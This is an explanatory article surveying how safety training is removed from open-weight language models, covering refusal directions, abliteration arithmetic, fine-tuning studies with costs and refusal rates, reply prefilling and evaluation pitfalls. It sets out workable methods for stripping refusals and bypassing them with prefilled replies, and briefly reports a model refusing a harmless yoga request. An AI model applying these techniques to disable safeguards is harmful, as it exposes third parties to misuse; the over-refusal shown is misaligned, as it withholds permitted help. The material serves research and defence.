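# Removal of Safety Training from Open-Weight Models, and the Modified Models That Result

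## Open weights, safety training and the ways a released model can be changed

A language model produces text by calculating what is likely to come next from the text so far, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers. Others publish them as files that anyone can download, run and alter, and these models are called open-weight models. Most developers also train their models to decline requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. The effect of that training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the files can change the weights until the model stops declining, then share the result. Such modified models circulate publicly, usually labelled "uncensored".

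Journalists and companies often call these releases "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls most of them "open-weight" instead, because their developers withhold the training data and code. People who have a model's weights can alter it without either.

### What training puts into the weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 61 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time whenever the network's output differs from the target output.

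Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a pretrained model, often called a "base model", which holds most of the knowledge the finished product will have but does not reliably answer questions. It may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might.

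Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers to imitate and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of output more likely. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches a model to refuse or deflect harmful requests. Developers also write attacks on their own models and train them to refuse those too. In *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this practice important but imperfect, since attackers keep finding new attacks.

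A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model from Meta for instructions on robbing a bank, and it answered "I can't fulfill that request." Safety training had made that sentence the most likely continuation, and no separate component had checked the question. The training worked partly through what researchers call the refusal direction, the direction in a model's internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers.

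### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A hosted model runs on machines that the provider controls. The provider can add system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the weights, such as input and output filters, account checks and monitoring. It can also replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back in the same way.

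OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that, after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. A hosting site can delist a model, which deters casual users, but copies on other sites and private disks keep working. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release "one-directional", since a closed model can be opened later but an open one cannot be closed.

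A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but the person running the model decides whether to use them. Only the safeguards trained into the weights reliably come with the model. How well those safeguards hold up after release depends on their tamper resistance, which is the effort it takes to undo them by changing the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make undoing them laborious.

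Hosted models can also lose some of their safety training, because some providers let customers fine-tune them through a programming interface. The provider still holds the weights, however, and can inspect the training data or close the customer's account.

### Four kinds of modification

A derivative is any model made by altering, combining or compressing a released one. The safety-trained model it came from is its original model. An uncensored model is a derivative that its maker built or marketed to refuse few or no requests, though studies use different criteria for what counts as uncensored.

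Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular form that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If *W* is a matrix of weights, the modified model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are long and thin. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, and a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072, less than one percent as many. Some people fine-tune on harmful questions with compliant answers to remove refusals. Far more fine-tune for harmless reasons, but this can also weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned models from ordinary data such as general instructions and mathematics problems, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

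Weight edits change a model's weights by direct calculation rather than ordinary training. The relevant kind here is abliteration, which suppresses the model's internal refusal signal to remove safety behaviour deliberately. Large models can be edited this way too. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) examines a published edit of a model with 320 billion parameters and reports that it lowered the model's refusal rate by between 41 and 89 percentage points.

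Merges combine the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. People usually merge models to combine their strengths, but a merge can also inherit a lack of refusals from one of its parent models, and some makers choose the parents for that reason. Merging can also weaken safety behaviour by accident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers blended two chat models back towards their pretrained versions to get better-calibrated answers, and scores on a test of toxic output worsened to about the pretrained level. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes merges that restore safety behaviour lost in fine-tuning.

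Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit copy, every weight takes one of sixteen values and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. People almost always quantize a model to run it on hardware with less memory, so any effect on refusals is normally a side effect, and its direction is hard to predict. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that after quantization one small model complied with fewer manipulative prompts, while another more often continued into harmful content when given the opening words of a compliant reply.

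### Why jailbreaking is something else

Jailbreaking means writing a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by setting up a role-play or putting the request in code. This does not change the weights, so the model refuses again in the next conversation if the trick is not used, and a provider who learns of the trick can train or filter against it. Fine-tuning, weight edits, merges and quantization do change the weights, and everyone who later uses the modified weights gets the altered behaviour without a special prompt.

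Common usage blurs this distinction. Uploaders sometimes put "jailbreak" in the names of models whose weights they have changed, so *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of such models, had to include the word among its search terms. Someone running a model locally can also write the first few words of its reply ("Sure, here is") and let it continue. This bypasses many refusals without modifying the model, since it changes only the text the model works from. Kaya uses the technique for measurement and notes that it is not a realistic attack on local weights, because a person who has them can simply remove the safety training.

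### From release to a laptop

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron, with eight billion weights. It teaches Heron to refuse harmful requests, tests it, and publishes it on a model hub, a public site where people share models. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up 16 gigabytes. The test results in the company's documentation apply only to this file.

A week later a stranger downloads Heron, abliterates it and uploads the result as a new repository. A second person merges that version with a Heron derivative fine-tuned for writing fiction. A third, who may have no interest in refusals, quantizes the merge to about 4.5 bits per weight, producing a 4.5-gigabyte file. A student finds this file through the hub's search page and opens it on a laptop in a runtime, the software that loads a model's weights and runs it. The model then works without an internet connection.

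Five parties handled the weights before the student did, counting whoever made the fiction derivative, and in this example only the company tested its version for safety. The model's ancestry may be hard to reconstruct. On Hugging Face, the predominant hub, uploaders can name the model they started from, and the site either infers the relationship or uses the one the uploader states. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four relationships: fine-tune, adapter (which covers LoRA), merge and quantized version. It has no separate category for abliteration. It uses "base model" for whatever a derivative was made from, so Heron would count as a base model there despite its safety training.

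Some paths are shorter. OpenAI itself quantized most of the weights of gpt-oss during post-training, so the original release was already compressed. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Measuring refusal

Researchers measure a model's behaviour by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests and sorting the responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests it refuses, and the compliance rate is the share it complies with. Suppose Heron gets 100 requests and refuses 60, complies with 25, deflects 10 with a lecture or a safe alternative, and produces gibberish for 5. Its refusal rate is 60 percent and its compliance rate is 25 percent. A study that counted every non-refusal as a success for the attacker would report 40 percent. Many papers give an "attack success rate", which *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines as the number of responses labelled unsafe divided by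 the number of harmful requests.

The labels usually come from a judge, a second language model that classifies each answer. Judges make large studies practical, and sometimes they agree closely. The two that Cao and colleagues used gave the same verdict on compliance for 98.7 percent of answers from the LoRA models. But two judges can make the same errors. Kaya checked a judge against human labels and estimated that, for one model whose replies had been started for it, the judge found harm in 21.1 percent of replies and a human reader in 38.3 percent. Much of the gap involved replies cut off at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), just as the model was beginning to comply.

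Individual answers are also unstable. In Kaya's tests, the judge's label differed between a model and its nearly identical 8-bit copy on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, though the overall compliance rate hardly changed. A single prompt that flips from refusal to compliance is therefore weak evidence that a modification had any effect. A derivative's compliance rate is also hard to interpret without the original's, since the unmodified models in the study by Cao and colleagues had rates ranging from 0.7 to 24.3 percent.

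A model that complies with a harmful request may also answer it incorrectly. A judge that marks an answer as compliant has normally checked only that the model tried to do what was asked. Removing refusals exposes capabilities the model gained in pretraining and adds little to them. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat when its models' safety behaviour was blended away. OpenAI went further and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b specifically for harmful work in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field. That was a developer's 2025 assessment of its own model, and it does not carry over to stronger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the maximum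 capability of models stripped of safety training keeps increasing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of model internals can explain why a modification works. A refusal rate alone can't show whether a model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or still draws it and answers anyway. Cao and colleagues read the internal activations of their 138 models and found the distinction intact in all of them. This method shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

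Controlled experiments start from a known original, change one thing and measure before and after, so they are the best evidence of a change's effects and side effects. Their results are specific to the models, data and settings tested. Even when only the random seed changed, runs of the same fine-tuning recipe differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points, and in one case by 26. Experiments also don't measure how often people outside laboratories make the same changes.

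Researchers study modified models through the records their makers leave, including model descriptions, published tools and upload dates. These records document methods and stated motives, but the makers write them, and people who keep their models private leave none. Repository counts indicate scale but rely on labels. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", which misses unlabelled models and may include some that still refuse requests. Download totals are even less precise, because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. One person who downloads a file onto three machines can be counted three times, and copies shared elsewhere are not counted.

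Tests of published derivatives check whether the files people download behave as labelled. The tests are laborious, so samples are small (20 modified models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*), and the results depend on how the testers chose the models. When several people have modified a derivative in turn, its compliance rate alone doesn't show which modification changed its behaviour.

Observing how models are distributed and run can show which file formats and runtimes are popular and what hardware they need, but not what people do with a model on their own laptops. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor deployments or trace a particular misuse to its source. The hub that served the file offers hardly more information, since its records can show that someone downloaded Heron but not what the student typed.

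## What the study of model internals shows about why refusals can be removed

The fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues examined still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in their activations, but many of them complied more often than before fine-tuning. Recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it therefore seem to be partly separate steps inside a model. Researchers can now explain the refusal step in fair detail, including why it takes so little to disable, but they disagree about its exact structure.

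### Refusal as a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads these numbers and adds its own output to them. The numbers are called activations and, unlike weights, they change with every input. The list has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight version. Such a list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in the space is a pattern of change across all the entries.

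Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate direction. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour least.

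A difference between averages is only a correlation, so the researchers ran two causal tests. In the first, they added the difference to the activations while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga because it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". In the second, they removed that direction from the activations at every layer and token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers.

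The refusal direction also helps explain a kind of jailbreak called an adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense, found by computer search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights, the suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with a harmless request, while random text of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues tested only one model and one suffix.

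### The arithmetic of removal

Let *x* be a list of activations and *r* the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Removing the direction means replacing *x* with

*x′* = *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*

The dot product *x*·*r* measures how far *x* extends along *r*, and the formula subtracts that part of *x*. The part at right angles to *r* doesn't change.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r* = (0.6, 0.8). Adding the difference to the harmless average gives the harmful average, as in the yoga test. For removal, the harmful average extends 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 units along *r*, and subtracting 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.12, −0.84). The harmless average extends 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2 units along *r*, and subtracting −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) also leaves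 (1.12, −0.84).

The two averages now coincide, so a later layer that relied on the gap between them can no longer use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The average for harmful requests moved 4.8 units and the average for harmless requests only 0.2, which is why the gap can disappear while ordinary behaviour barely changes.

Removing *r* always makes the two averages equal, because they differed only along *r*. The harmless average moved only slightly because of the numbers in the example. If harmless activations had extended far along *r*, removing it would have changed them too. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that in real models the harmless average does have a component along the refusal direction, and that several later methods try to correct for this. The example also covers only averages, while individual requests vary around them and still differ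 in thousands of other dimensions, so a model without its refusal direction can still tell a question about robbing a bank from one about opening an account.

The same projection works on weights. If a matrix *W* writes its output into the residual stream, replacing it with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W* removes the component along *r* from each of its columns, so the matrix can no longer write in that direction, whatever the input. Arditi and colleagues prove that doing this to all such matrices is equivalent to projecting the activations at every step, and abliteration started from this result. Someone who edits the weights of an open-weight model can save them to a file and share them, whereas a change to activations has to be repeated every time the model runs.

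Removing one direction does not always remove every refusal. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the test, the refusal rate fell from 68 to 20 percent on harmful requests and stayed at zero on benign ones.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Much of the effect of safety training lies in how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1 percent of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for a pretrained Gemma model from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

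Pretraining data contains plenty of text in which an apology is followed by a refusal to help, so a pretrained model continues an apology with a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words likely, and chat models seem to have learned this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that chat models and their pretrained versions assigned to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. This explains why writing the start of a model's reply bypasses so many refusals. As the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

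It also helps explain why fine-tuning works so fast. The team trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness of safety training to the training data and to how reinforcement learning works. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins to explain how to build a bomb and then stops. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, so once those replies reliably open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

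If that diagnosis is right, different training should produce deeper refusals, and to some extent it does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful answers 2.7 times as strongly as DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. A model's internal signal that text is harmful may not be shallow, however. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal became easier to read as a harmful answer grew longer, provided the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and read the activations at those tokens.

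### What training leaves in place

Preference training can change a model's behaviour while barely changing the abilities behind it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model from OpenAI. They found vectors in its weights that make insults and obscenities more likely when the text triggers them. They then used DPO to train the model away from toxic language, which lowered its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

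The toxic vectors were still there, almost unchanged. Each part of the network had changed only slightly, but together these changes shifted the activations so that they avoided the region that triggers the vectors. To check this, Lee and colleagues enlarged that region for just seven vectors. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency.

GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and avoiding swear words is a different task from refusing a request, so the experiment is best treated as a clear example of a mechanism that may operate elsewhere. Young cites a related 2024 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that safety fine-tuning minimally changed certain weights, sending unsafe inputs towards a region where those weights have little effect. Pretraining may also supply part of the refusal mechanism, which safety training would then strengthen. *There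 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues showing that pretrained models already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them.

Refusals can depend on a small share of a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models for its importance in refusing harmful requests and, separately, for its importance in following ordinary instructions. About 3 percent of the weights ranked high on the first score but not on the second. Setting these weights to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 0 to over 90 percent, with only moderate damage to its accuracy on ordinary tasks. The team also split each weight matrix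 into simpler components, called ranks, and found that fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, about 2.5 percent, had a similar role.

Subtracting the second score was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing without sparing those that ordinary tasks also needed, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. So the weights behind safety and general ability overlap, and the 3 percent covers only the safety weights that someone can remove with little loss of general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the research group EleutherAI, found that amplifying the internal features behind refusal made a model harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on several unrelated benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

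Altering a small set of weights can break a model's refusals, but freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning doesn't reliably preserve refusals. Wei and colleagues tested such freezing while fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. With ten training examples, freezing about two thirds of the weights cut the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 53 to 23 percent. With 100 examples, the share was 89 percent with freezing and 94 percent without it. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original refusal mechanism.

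### One direction, several or a cone

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model they tested has a direction that can switch refusal on and off. Their tests don't rule out other such directions, and they call their result "more of an existence proof". Most of the later dispute is about what else in the models is involved in refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals, removing it stopped them, and answers to harmless requests stayed the same. They then searched for cones made up of such directions. Two directions at right angles, *b*₁ and *b*₂, define a cone containing every combination λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ with non-negative coefficients, which is the quarter-plane between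 them. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The effect weakened as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

Two directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction and found that a second, at right angles to it, also weakened in later layers, because those layers mix the activations in non-linear ways. They therefore set a stricter condition for independence, that removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. In each model, several directions nearly met this condition and still affected refusal. In a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the standard direction alone, which is good evidence that they act through different mechanisms. One weakness is that the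 team optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which it had generated using the standard direction.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, describe refusal as a curved surface on which many closely related directions express one concept. They argue that methods that force these directions to be at right angles break refusal into artificial pieces.

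Joad and colleagues also studied refusals that have little to do with safety. They computed directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks that a text model cannot do, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The directions differed, with most pairs having a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any one of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and benign requests together. The wording of the refusals did vary by direction. One direction made a model say it was confused, and another made it cite the law or say that it was not human.

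Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. On a mixed pool of requests, removing most directions computed from a single set eliminated few refusals, whereas removing a direction computed from all 11 sets together eliminated between 69.5 and 87.1 percent, depending on the model. Geometry may explain some of the difference between adding and removing. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding a large amount of one also pushes activations a long way along the other, but removing one leaves about 87 percent of the other's length (√(1 − 0.5²)). Joad and colleagues offer a further explanation. Using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger number of more specific features, they found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and a long tail tied to particular topics or styles.

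The evidence for a single direction is strongest for safety refusals. According to Young's summary, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that one dimension is enough to steer refusals triggered by safety training, but that even five dimensions failed to capture refusals in general contexts in the two models tested. Young also cites Pan and colleagues, who found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B and that smaller ones, such as one for role-play, modified it.

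These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A model can represent refusal in many dimensions and still stop refusing when a single direction is removed, so finding a cone does not show that the whole cone must be removed. This could change in larger models. *Exploring the multi dimensional refusal subspace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents experiments, particularly on reasoning models, as evidence that a single direction is not enough for larger models. Joad and colleagues also make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, where the mechanism may have more redundancy.

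### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

Arditi and colleagues were unsure what their direction represented, and suggested that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method could not settle this because it compared harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so harm and refusal always occurred together.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their activations. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they took the harmfulness direction from the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens that follow it, just before the reply. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce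 refusals without reversing the model's assessment of whether the request was harmful. The assessment and the response can also differ without any intervention, as when a model refuses a request that its activations mark as harmless.

Experiments in removing refusals are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Cao and colleagues found much the same after fine-tuning on ordinary data. A model that has stopped refusing usually still has the information that a request is dangerous, but has lost the link between that information and its reply. Some proposed defences try to strengthen this link or read the harmfulness signal directly.

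### From a mechanism to a particular model

These findings do not let researchers predict how a given model will respond to a given edit. Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2 chat models, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to models they did not test. Even within the models studied, the parts where researchers can detect that an instruction is harmful are not necessarily the parts that produce refusals. In the smaller Llama 2 model, Wei and colleagues could use over half of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to separate harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95 percent accuracy, but removing the most accurate heads disabled refusals less cleanly than removing the weights they had found by scoring.

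Young compared older and newer releases from several model families and found that whether the newer one resisted editing depended on the pair, the method and how far the edit was allowed to shift the model's output probabilities. One edit of Gemma 4 31B, using the standard difference between averages, left it refusing about as often as before, and the study did not establish why. Resistance can have causes other than refusal occupying more dimensions. In some architectures, a normalisation step after each block lets part of the removed direction back into the residual stream. Later layers can also partly compensate for a disabled component, and poorly chosen example requests can make the estimate of the direction inaccurate. Young also cites a model with 7 billion weights that its developers trained to resist attacks. Its refusal mechanism moved to an earlier layer but remained low-dimensional.

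## Experiments that remove refusals by fine-tuning

Four papers from the autumn of 2023 showed that a little extra training could remove the refusals from leading chat models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log *p* over all the examples, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to an example answer. The sum has no term that rewards keeping the model's earlier refusals.

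### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, ran the cheapest of these experiments, using a hosted model. They uploaded ten harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, paid less than $0.20, and got back a model that answered nearly any harmful request. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used 100 examples and about an hour on one GPU to remove refusals, and succeeded with all eight open-weight models they tried.

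*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) removed refusals from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) did the same to the largest Llama 2 chat model, also for under $200. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) extended this work to Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models.

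| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost or time | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | 10 | under $0.20 | answers with the worst harmfulness score: 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 10 | 5 weight updates | the same measure: 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 13B | 100 | about 1 GPU hour | harmful questions answered: 0% → 99.5% |
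| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 13B | about 18,000 | under $200 | harmful requests refused: 99.0% → 2.1% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 70B | about 5,000 | under $200 | harmful requests refused: 95% → 0.6% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | requests about illegal activities attempted: 3.1% → 95.4% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | the same sets | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | the same measure: 6.2% → 96.9% |

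The rows in the table can't be ranked against each other, because each team measured something different. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives. Gade and colleagues calculated their refusal rates by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Yang and colleagues filtered answers by rule and then checked the rest by hand, since some models objected at first and then helped anyway. Volkov found eleven methods in the literature for calculating an attack success rate.

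The training carried over to requests unlike the examples. Yang and colleagues tested their models on 200 questions from three categories of harm left out of the training data. Although the training was only in English, the modified Llama 2 13B answered 98.5 percent of the same questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French, up from just under 20 percent in each language. One would expect this if most refusals depend on a shared mechanism, as the work on refusal directions suggests, but not if the model had merely memorised answers to particular questions.

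Beyond a certain point, more data added little. The same Llama model answered 93 percent of the questions after training on 50 examples and all of them after training on 500. The smaller Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues trained had a harmfulness rate of 50 percent with 10 examples and 80 percent with either 50 or 100. The thousands of examples in the BadLlama series were probably more than were needed to get a model to stop refusing.

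A person who wants an unrestricted model could also start from the pretrained version, which has no safety training to remove. Yang and colleagues explain that the chat model is a more attractive target because it can already follow instructions and hold a conversation, and fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset leaves those skills in place.

### Why it costs so little

LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, is part of the reason this fine-tuning costs so little. Some weight matrices in the 70-billion-weight Llama models have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 numbers each. For a matrix of that size, a LoRA of rank 8 adds one matrix of 8,192 by 8 and another of 8 by 8,192, so it trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.2 percent as many. Doubling the sides of the matrix quadruples the full count but only doubles the LoRA count at the same rank, so the saving grows with the size of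 the model.

Most of that saving is in memory. Ordinary training stores several extra values for each weight to work out how to adjust it. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model, or 12 bytes per weight. LoRA needs the extra values only for the numbers it trains, and the fixed weights can be quantized. Lermen and colleagues stored each fixed weight in 8 bits, which reduced the memory needed for the 70-billion-weight model to between 70 and 80 gigabytes, small enough for a single large GPU. The amount of calculation falls much less, because every example still has to pass through all the original weights.

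LoRA also makes the result easy to share. The 131,072 numbers in the example take up a quarter of a megabyte at 16 bits each, and Volkov gives the size of a complete set of added matrices for Llama 3 as under 100 megabytes. Anyone who has the original model can attach a file of these matrices to it.

Removal was also cheap without LoRA. Yang and colleagues trained every weight in their models, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. Gade and colleagues report that they stayed under $200 without LoRA, although Volkov later described their run as using it. A more basic reason for the low cost is that fine-tuning needs so few examples. It keeps what the model learned in pretraining and has to change only how the model responds to one class of request. Pretraining the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 took 368,640 GPU hours, which Gade and colleagues price at about $553,000, more than 2,700 times their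 budget. Meta also hired over 350 people for just the first stage of its safety training.

### Compliance and useful answers

These experiments all establish a price at which someone can remove refusals, but not how many people have done so. Both Gade et al. and Lermen et al. withheld their modified weights and training data to avoid adding to that number.

A low refusal rate doesn't mean that the answers are good, so researchers usually run general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues' Llama 2 70B went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Volkov's Llama 3 8B kept its scores on most tests after LoRA training but fell from 76 to 68 percent on grade-school mathematics. Researchers can use such benchmarks to rule out general damage, but can learn little from them about whether a model's instructions for a crime would work.

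Gade and colleagues came closer to answering that question by having an evaluator rate each answer as completely unhelpful, moderately helpful or very helpful. BadLlama's average fell between moderately and very helpful. This is better evidence than a search for stock phrases, but one lay reader's impression of helpfulness is not a test of accuracy. Yang and colleagues had two annotators rate how harmful the answers were, and the annotators put 76 percent in the most extreme category. These ratings also describe how the text reads, not whether it is accurate.

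### Reasoning models, mixtures of experts and the current price

The 2023 models were small by later standards and answered straight away. Newer ones often generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights. Neither change seems to have made refusals harder to remove.

Lermen and colleagues had already removed most of the refusals from one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, while lowering its scores on two general benchmarks by less than one percentage point. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the same for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that is also a mixture of experts. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples of a jailbreak, which built the jailbreak into its weights with little loss in the quality of its answers. The method also worked on the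 strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune at the time, despite the companies' moderation systems.

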